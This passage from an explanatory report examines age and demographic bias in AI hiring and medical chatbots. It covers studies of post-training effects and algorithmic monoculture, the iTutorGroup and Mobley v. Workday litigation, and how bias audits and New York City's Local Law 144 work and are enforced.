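The four base models that responded least to skills had almost no age gap. A model that barely uses the profile can't discriminate much based on it. Post-training may therefore have exposed a bias from pre-training by teaching these models to use the profiles, rather than creating a new one. This can't be the whole explanation, since GLM 4 and Olmo 3 already responded to skills and their age gaps grew by several points. In Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1 the gap shrank, so post-training doesn't always make age bias worse.

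The research institute AllenAI publishes copies of its Olmo model from each stage of post-training, which makes it possible to compare the stages. The age gap was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 9.4 after preference optimisation and 9.3 after the final reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in the model's use of qualifications. This suggests that the cause may lie in the example answers used for fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from one model, and Bone and colleagues did not identify which examples might be responsible.

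Chen and Xiao found that forcing a model to choose can make a slight preference look large. Bone and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training again moved the results against older applicants, by 0.075 of a point. A difference this small would matter mainly to applicants close to a cut-off.

### When many employers use similar models

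A small bias can do more damage if every employer has the same one. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, so they tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. Bone and colleagues take the idea from computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who compared it to planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

Suppose someone applies to ten firms and has a 70% chance of rejection at each. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten rely on the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 70%. The expected number of rejections is seven in both cases, but under this monoculture every applicant is either accepted by all ten firms or rejected by all ten.

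Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. If each model's choice were random, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

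Most of the increase from 5.6% to 17.3% probably has little to do with age. The post-trained models agreed more about who was better qualified, and ten good recruiters would also agree to reject a poor match. The difference between older and younger applicants does relate to age, because the same profiles appeared with both early and recent graduation years. Of 1,000 profiles, about 201 were shut out with an early graduation year and 145 with a recent one.

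The experiment was much simpler than a real labour market. Each applicant had only one rival, whereas real firms differ in their applicant pools, prompts and cut-offs, and some have people who check the results. The models were also small enough to run on a single processor, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that buying from different suppliers may not protect applicants from shared biases. Developers draw on some of the same web text and public fine-tuning data, which could give their models similar biases. An audit of one firm would not reveal this similarity, so Bone and colleagues propose that regulators measure how closely the biases of different firms' systems agree.

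### Why other studies seem to favour older workers

Two other studies appear to contradict these results. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 version of ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience. They then asked the model to score each résumé from 1 to 100. It scored older applicants higher, and the increase was larger for men than for women.

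The effect was small. After allowing for occupation and name, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so a 60-year-old would score less than one point above a 40-year-old. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that older men's résumés scored highest "even when they were based on the same initial information". That information was the request to write a résumé for a given job. The résumés differed, so the experiment does not show that the model would score the same résumé differently under a man's name than under a woman's.

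The second study, *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked ten models whether they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, then repeated the question with the ages swapped. It did this in 12 languages, collecting 720 answers per model. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative numbers favour older workers, nine of the ten models averaged below zero. Most of the averages were mild, such as −0.28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper's table shows MiMo V2 Flash leaning slightly but not significantly towards younger workers, although the abstract says that all ten models favoured older workers.

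"Favoured" is too strong a word for how most of the models rated older workers. GPT-5.2 disagreed with both the statement in favour of younger workers and the one in favour of older workers, but it disagreed with the first more firmly. Its score of −0.28 is the average of −1.47 for the first statement and +0.91 for the second. Guey and colleagues reversed the sign of the second score before averaging, so +0.91 also means disagreement. When the scores are read this way, Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that on balance agreed that older workers were the better choice.

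GPT-4o mini may have given older applicants higher scores because it had written longer careers for them, and the main analysis did not control for years of experience. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model that scored freelancers gave some of its heaviest penalties for too little experience. For example, a model might add 0.2 points for each year of experience and subtract 0.1 for each year of age. If each extra year of age comes with 0.8 extra years of experience, scores rise by 0.06 points per year of age (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1). An analysis that leaves out experience would then make the model appear to prefer older people, although it penalises age.

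Bone and colleagues' experiment gave older applicants no extra experience to offset their age, which makes it the better test of whether an early graduation year counts against someone. But the lack of extra experience may also make older applicants look worse than a full résumé would. A senior project engineer who graduated in 1999 seems to have risen more slowly than one who graduated in 2018, and a model might be reacting to that. Real older applicants can usually list more experience, so a model could penalise their age and still rank many of them above younger applicants.

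The gap between opinions and choices probably explains much of the disagreement with *BiasLab*. A model can learn in post-training to reject sweeping claims about age without learning to ignore a graduation year. Both studies tested versions of GLM. GLM-4.7 Flash leaned very slightly towards older workers when asked for its opinion, while GLM 4 had the largest bias against them when choosing applicants, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving a model a role, such as recruiter, exposed biases that did not appear when researchers asked it directly.

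A model's choices can also fail to show how competent it represents a person as being. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families on sentences by experts and by beginners. They used the difference as a measure of how competent a model represents someone as being. Raising this measure in the smallest model increased the share of applicants it would hire from 50% to 75%, and lowering it cut the share to 25%.

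In the hiring test, the measure varied with the race and sex suggested by an applicant's name, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. A different prompt or further training might cause hiring rates to differ, but nobody has shown that this happens in real hiring. The test covered only one type of job, and the study did not compare older and younger adults.

The effect of model generation is harder to assess because no one has yet run the same matched age test on both generations. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and Bone and colleagues' models from 2025 or later, so age bias may have changed in between, as racial bias seems to have. Generation is a poor explanation for the disagreement between Bone and colleagues and *BiasLab*, since both tested recent models. The evidence best fits a pattern in which models rate experience highly and reject age stereotypes when asked, but still tend to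 pick the younger of two applicants who seem equally qualified.

### Patient demographics and medical chatbots

Researchers test medical chatbots in much the same way, by presenting the same case several times and changing only the patient's description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises one of the largest tests, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

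A sixfold difference is large, although in a test with this many answers even trivial differences can be statistically significant. It is less clear who was worse off. More urgent care might help a patient whose illness doctors tend to underestimate, while an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks for no benefit. Some details about a patient may also be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover. Income does not affect whether a scan would help, so the difference by income is harder to defend.

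Other tests report a flip rate, the share of cases in which changing one detail changes the answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews work on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In one test of five commercial models, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions. Interpreting a flip rate requires knowing how often the model changes its answer when the question stays the same. If that happens 10% of the time, a flip rate of 9.9% is no evidence of bias. Flips can also go in both directions and cancel out, as they did when GPT-oss-120b screened job applicants.

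One triage test in the same review was more informative because it used what later happened to the patients as a standard for judging whether a change in priority was harmful. Most of these tests lack such a standard. Mentioning a patient's age, homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use or frequent earlier visits led to harmful changes, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. The finding on age matters because many hospital patients are old and many audits of medical chatbots look only at race and sex.

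The null result for insurance may not hold elsewhere. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. The models' answers often varied with a patient's sex, ethnicity, income or insurance, and less often with education. Qwen, for example, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's. The models also differed on the same task, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one applies to another.

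Bias can also affect the advice people get when they consult a chatbot themselves. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) asked medical questions on behalf of imaginary patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities, and found systematic differences in the language of the answers. The study was exploratory, and differently worded advice is not necessarily worse, since a good doctor also explains things differently to a teenager and an 80-year-old.

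Researchers often use a second language model to grade the answers, and the choice of grader can also affect the results. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) used hundreds of simulated mental-health patients and varied both the model that answered and the one that graded. It concluded that a significant result from one such set-up may not generalise to others. Audits can also be difficult to repeat, because most test commercial models through online services that do not identify the exact version. Researchers who repeat an audit may therefore test a different model without knowing it.

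## Age-discrimination cases against hiring software

An experiment like Bone and colleagues' shows how a model treats invented applicants, but a court has to decide what happened to real applicants and who is responsible.

### A written age limit: EEOC v. iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, sued the company under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. According to the EEOC, one woman gave her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection.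 She then sent an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, or at most about $1,825 each. The company denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

The software compared each applicant's date of birth with a limit that someone had typed in, and it learned nothing from past hiring. The alleged discrimination therefore didn't require AI, though people often describe this as the first AI discrimination settlement. Because the rule was explicit, the EEOC had a simple case of disparate treatment, and one pair of applications was enough to expose the rule. A score from a model trained on past hiring is harder to challenge, partly because applicants rarely find out their scores.

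### Mobley's complaint against Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells personnel software that many large employers use to collect job applications. Mobley did not sue any of the employers. He said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). In later versions of the complaint, the number is more than 100.

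According to Clearinghouse's case summary in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley try again. She dismissed it because he had not alleged enough to make Workday legally responsible or identified a specific practice that caused a disparity. Mobley filed a new version in February. In July 2024, Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed the disparate-impact claims, which do not require him to prove intent, to proceed.

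Lin pointed to the number and timing of the rejections. Some of the emails arrived outside business hours and within an hour of Mobley's application. Together with Mobley's allegation that Workday's systems relied on biased training data, this made it plausible that algorithms were rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. The ruling did not establish that any of this happened, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

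A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they may appear. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, summarising a Reuters report). If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 0.04%. If he applied for competitive jobs with a 2% chance each, it would be 13%. The timing suggests automation, but an employer can also set a simple rule that instantly rejects anyone who, say, lacks a required licence.

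### Can a software vendor be an employer's agent?

Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, so Mobley needed a reason why it should bind a company that sells them software. He argued, among other things, that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected this because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for its customers, as Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She accepted another theory, that Workday could be the employers' agent. The argument goes like this:

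1. The federal laws on job discrimination by race, sex, age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. A business becomes an agent if an employer delegates part of its hiring to it.
3. Workday's customers delegate the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others to its software.
4. Workday can therefore be liable if the software discriminates.

The parties disagree most about the third step. Lin wrote that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and did more than apply employers' criteria by rote. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends Lin's approach and argues that a company could be an agent if its scores affect who advances, but not if it supplies only a database.

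A difficulty with the theory is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it. Employers cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's models, let alone direct them, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch a feature off, change its settings, overrule its results or end the contract. They cannot dictate how the software reaches each score, but a lawyer is still a client's agent even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's professional judgement.

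Workday also stresses how much its customers control, but it does so to argue that they are responsible for the results. This defence could help or hurt Workday, because greater employer control over the tools makes it easier to satisfy the control part of the definition of an agent, but harder to show that Workday itself took part in the decisions.

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 but has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring, as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. Workday has also argued that courts should give less weight to the EEOC's views since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Chang argues that neither change undermines the agent theory, because the theory relies on the statutes' wording and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".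 That seems right, but no appeals court has reviewed Lin's ruling.

### Does the federal age law protect applicants from disparate impact?

Job applicants can sue over disparate impact by race or sex, but it is disputed whether they can sue over disparate impact by age, because Congress worded the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) differently.

The ADEA forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of age, which clearly protects applicants from deliberate discrimination. A separate provision forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the ADEA allows disparate-impact claims. The plaintiffs were serving police officers, and the Court did not settle whether applicants can bring such claims too.

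Two federal appeals courts, each sitting en banc (with its full bench), have ruled that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent to discriminate, under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit considered a tobacco company's guidelines, which told recruiters to favour people two or three years out of college and avoid those with eight to ten years' experience. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the Seventh Circuit considered a claim by a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job that called for no more than seven years' experience.

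Both courts relied mainly on the words "his employees". An applicant is not yet an employee, and in 1972 Congress added applicants to the matching provision on race and sex but not to the ADEA's. Supporters of the applicants reply that the provision protects "any individual", which is broader than "any employee". They add that Congress passed the ADEA largely because older people were struggling to find work, so it would be odd to leave hiring out. A judge in the same California district as Lin accepted the applicants' reading in 2017, in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*.

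Workday raised the issue in January 2026, citing the two appeals decisions and Congress's failed attempts to amend the ADEA to cover applicants (HR Dive, 2026). It also argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined the 2017 ruling. On 6 March Lin ruled for the applicants. She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed amendments, and that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference to the EEOC. Courts may still follow an agency's view that they find persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding position that the ADEA covers applicants.

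In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still appeal at the end of the case. The Ninth Circuit is free to disagree with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, but this may be the plaintiffs' weakest point of law. If they lose on it, their federal claim of disparate impact by age fails, however strong their evidence. The same claim would already fail in Chicago or Atlanta, where those two circuits' decisions are binding.

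### How five plaintiffs became more than 15,000

By 2025 four other people over 40 had joined Mobley's lawsuit. Each said they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and been rejected almost every time. Mobley asked to turn the age claim into a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join.

Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on 16 May 2025, in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The proposed group consisted of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that nobody fitted this description, because it did not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin replied that someone who got a "low" score from one of its tools might fit it, even if the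 tool could not reject anyone by itself.

Workday also argued that the applicants were too different to sue together, since they had different qualifications and applied to employers that used the tools in different ways. Lin thought they shared the most important question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. When Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

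Preliminary approval requires little evidence, and its only direct effect is to let the court notify people who may want to join. Chang reports that Workday disclosed about 1.1 billion applications processed in the relevant period. That figure overstates the number of potential members because one person can send hundreds of applications, and an application can go through Workday's platform without any AI feature scoring it.

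In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people whose applications had gone through AI features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. That December she approved a plan for notifying potential members. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined.

The plaintiffs also pursued claims of discrimination on grounds other than age. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's physical disability claim, but she allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. On 22 June she let the amended claims proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story. Workday had argued that California law did not cover people elsewhere who applied for jobs outside the state. Lin held that it could, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters.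 In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software can penalise gaps in employment, which may be a proxy for illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Such classes normally include everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out, so they could be far larger than the collective. Federal age claims must use an opt-in procedure, so the age class presumably relies on California law. Lin must also be satisfied with the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360 reports that in January she said evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

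Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective so that its members would have to sue separately. As of early December 2026 she had not ruled on either, and a hearing on both is set for 9 March 2027. She will look at the evidence more closely than she did in 2025.

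### The three features and the claim about training data

The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements for the job. Fetch finds the employer's past applicants and brings them to recruiters' attention. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore. Fetch could disadvantage people without rejecting them, because those it overlooks do not learn about the job.

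The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the training label would be something like "works here already", and it would reflect any bias in how the employer chose its staff. Suppose 25% of a firm's applicants are over 50 but only 10% of its staff are. A model that scores applicants on their resemblance to staff would then use clues about age to judge suitability, and would give older applicants lower scores.

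The effect on age could also go the other way. Staff grow older after a firm hires them, so its workforce may well be older than its applicants. A model trained on employees' current careers might favour long experience, while one trained on the résumés they applied with might favour youth. So whether existing staff are a biased label for age depends on what Workday recorded about them and when.

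It is also unclear how well the allegation fits each feature. In his 2024 complaint, Mobley made the allegation about another product, Workday Assessment Connector, which is not one of the three features named in Workday's November filing. He alleged that the product learned from a company's current employees and could detect that an employer disfavoured a protected group, then recommend fewer members of that group. Workday's lawyers told the court that the product only connects employers to other companies' AI tools, but they offered no evidence for this at the time.

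Workday describes Candidate Skills Match as comparing two documents, which would not require data on whom an employer had hired before. The tool could still disadvantage older people, for instance by failing to recognise an old name for a current skill, but that fault would not be inherited from past hiring decisions. Workday says that different companies built the features and trained them on different data. If so, a finding about one feature would not automatically apply to the others.

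### Workday's replies and the missing age data

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer decides whether to turn on a feature and how to configure it, and that the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. On this account, a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, and the score's influence could range from great to none, depending on whether recruiters read only the applications marked "strong" or ignore the score.

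This is a good argument against assuming that everyone suffered the same harm, but a weaker one against the claim that a biased score put all older applicants at a disadvantage, which was Lin's reason for letting them sue together in 2025. Employers' habits affect how many people lost an interview, but they would not make biased scores fair.

Workday also replies that there is "no evidence" that any of its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members. The collective covers only people whom the features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". Workday adds that no member has shown an injury traceable to the company. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than a fifth had one enabled. Applying through Workday is therefore poor evidence that its AI assessed the applicant. But applicants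 can hardly be expected to know whether it did, because Workday and its customers would hold any relevant records.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose an older applicant has a 4% chance of an interview at a firm without the features and a 2% chance at a firm with them. Someone who sent ten applications to each kind of firm would have a 54% chance of getting no interviews, and would then report the same result from both, even though the features had halved their chances at the firms that used them. Researchers would need interview rates for many similar applicants to detect such an effect, and people who joined a lawsuit because they were rejected are not a representative sample.

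The most serious gap is in the evidence about age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that the company and others handed over did not include it. Without ages, the plaintiffs cannot compare selection rates by age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.

Graduation years could supply some of the missing age data. In her 2025 order, Lin cited an earlier age case against Google in which the court told the parties to use graduation dates to work out whom to notify. But errors in these estimates would make the difference between age groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool passes 20% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the groups are the same size and graduation dates put a fifth of each in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%, a ratio of 0.67. That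 difference would still be visible in a large sample. The method also would not work for applicants who leave their graduation year off their résumés.

Workday told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. Qualifications can reveal age, so the test results would be more informative than the claim about what the technology looks at, but the plaintiffs have not seen them. Law360 reports that in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data. Outsiders therefore cannot check Workday's account of the results, though the ruling is not evidence that they were bad.

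To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity. They have identified the practices, but no court has found that any of the three features selects older applicants at a lower rate, that a feature caused any plaintiff to lose a job, or that Workday trained the features on biased data. Lin has ruled that Workday could be an agent if the allegations are true, but no court has found that it was one. Even if the plaintiffs prove that a feature caused an age disparity, Workday can argue under the ADEA that the feature relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

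### A different legal route: Kistler v. Eightfold

Another California lawsuit does not depend on proving a disparity. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold, the company whose hiring model Anzenberg and colleagues tested. They allege it used AI to compile reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they claim it gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold has said it uses data supplied by applicants and its customers.

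The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for giving people rights over their credit files, and on a similar California law. The federal law also covers some reports that companies prepare for employers. Where it applies, an employer must tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can then dispute mistakes.

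The main legal question is whether an AI-generated ranking counts as such a report. The plaintiffs do not need to know anyone's age or compare selection rates, because applicants of any age would have the same right to see their reports. A win would not show that Eightfold's model treats older people unfairly, and an accurate report could still contain a biased score. But applicants would at least learn that software had assessed them, which most of the people in the Workday case have been unable to establish.

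## What bias audits measure and what the law requires

A bias audit compares how a screening tool treats different groups, usually by calculating an impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants and passes 400 of the younger and 280 of the older. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio is

28% / 40% = 0.70.

In 1978 American regulators adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for such ratios. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure harms a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 320 older applicants, 40 more than it did. A smaller gap can still be unlawful, and an employer may be able to justify a larger one, so the guideline is not a legal limit. The 1978 document also excluded the federal age law, so applying the guideline to age means using a standard written for race and sex.

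### Sample size and pooling

If the same tool had screened only 50 people in each group and passed 20 and 14, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.40 to 1.22, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for 1,000 people in each group. By contrast, with a million applicants in each group, even the difference between selection rates of 40% and 39.8% would be statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.995.

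Auditors can get a larger sample by pooling data from several employers, but this can hide a gap at one of them. Suppose a small firm passes 80 of 200 younger applicants and 40 of 200 older ones, a ratio of 0.5. A large firm using the same tool passes 720 of 1,800 in each group. Together they pass 40% of younger applicants and 38% of older ones, a pooled ratio of 0.95.

Pooling can also create a gap between age groups that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one firm passes half of its applicants and another passes a tenth, and older people apply mostly to the second while younger people apply mostly to the first. The pooled ratio will be low even though each firm passes both groups at the same rate. An audit of pooled data therefore needs to show each employer's results as well.

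### Rankings, causes and justification

Some tools give every applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. An auditor can then compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but this comparison can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older people apply, and 250 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the older group's share to the younger group's is 1. If 45 of the 50 highest scorers are younger, a recruiter who reads only those 50 applications will see 9% of the younger applicants and 1% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.11.

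*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) applies nine measures to one ranking tool. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write résumés for 100 imaginary candidates and then add signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability. Changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the researchers' limits, but two measures of ranking gave borderline results. One borderline result came from the neutral résumés, so some of these warnings may be noise. The method is useful for testing age bias because it doesn't require real applicants' dates of birth.

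An impact ratio of 0.70 does not show why older applicants passed less often. The tool might mark down applicants with early graduation years, or the job might need a licence that fewer older applicants hold. A correspondence audit can test the first explanation by submitting applications that differ only in graduation year.

The ratio also does not show whether the gap is justified. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination by race and sex, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can reply that another practice would work as well and exclude fewer people. A court needs evidence about the job and the alternatives to judge that argument, and a table of selection rates does not contain it.

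A ratio of 1 can also hide unfairness. Suppose 60 of 100 older applicants and 40 of 100 younger applicants could do a job, and a tool passes 40 able people from each group. Its ratio is 1, but it rejects a third of the able older applicants and none of the able younger ones.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to make employers commission and publish bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency may not screen people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide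 one. The vendor does not have to get an audit, though it may arrange one for its customers.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability, so a complete audit could fail to reveal that a tool rejected every applicant over 50. The requirements are a minimum, so an employer could add age voluntarily.

The city's rules narrow the law further. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people who have not applied for a specific job is also exempt. Workday's Fetch, which searches an employer's past applicants, might fall outside the law for that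 reason.

Companies may pool their data for an audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Auditors may not guess anyone's sex or race, so they leave out people who did not state them and report how many they left out.

Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they publish its size and selection rate. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90, so the ratio for such a small group is unreliable. But the 2% rule depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In an audit of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a very precise estimate.

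The city's guidance says that the law does not require employers to take any specific action after a bad audit result, and it refers them to other discrimination laws. A published ratio could matter under those laws. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State has amended its Human Rights Law to spell out when a practice with a disparate impact is lawful.

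### How the city has enforced it

*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The study could not determine how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may have decided that the law does not cover its software.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had received only two complaints during the audit period, according to Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that people could not get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls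 to the city's hotline never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including cases where the auditor's independence was in doubt. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations. The review covered only companies that had published audits, so it provides no information about employers that ignored the law altogether.

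The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. That refusal matters because applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about.

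Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. A city bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI watchdog office with its own complaint portal. Neither tougher enforcement nor the new office would extend the audits to cover age.

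### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump told all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws against disparate impact. His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination from unequal outcomes and pushes employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. It also instructed the Attorney General to begin repealing disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, which include most hospitals.

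An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue, as the Workday plaintiffs have done, but they are less likely to get help from a federal investigator who can demand records. Under the order, the Attorney General is also to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, and the order names age as well as race and sex.

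### State laws on hiring tools

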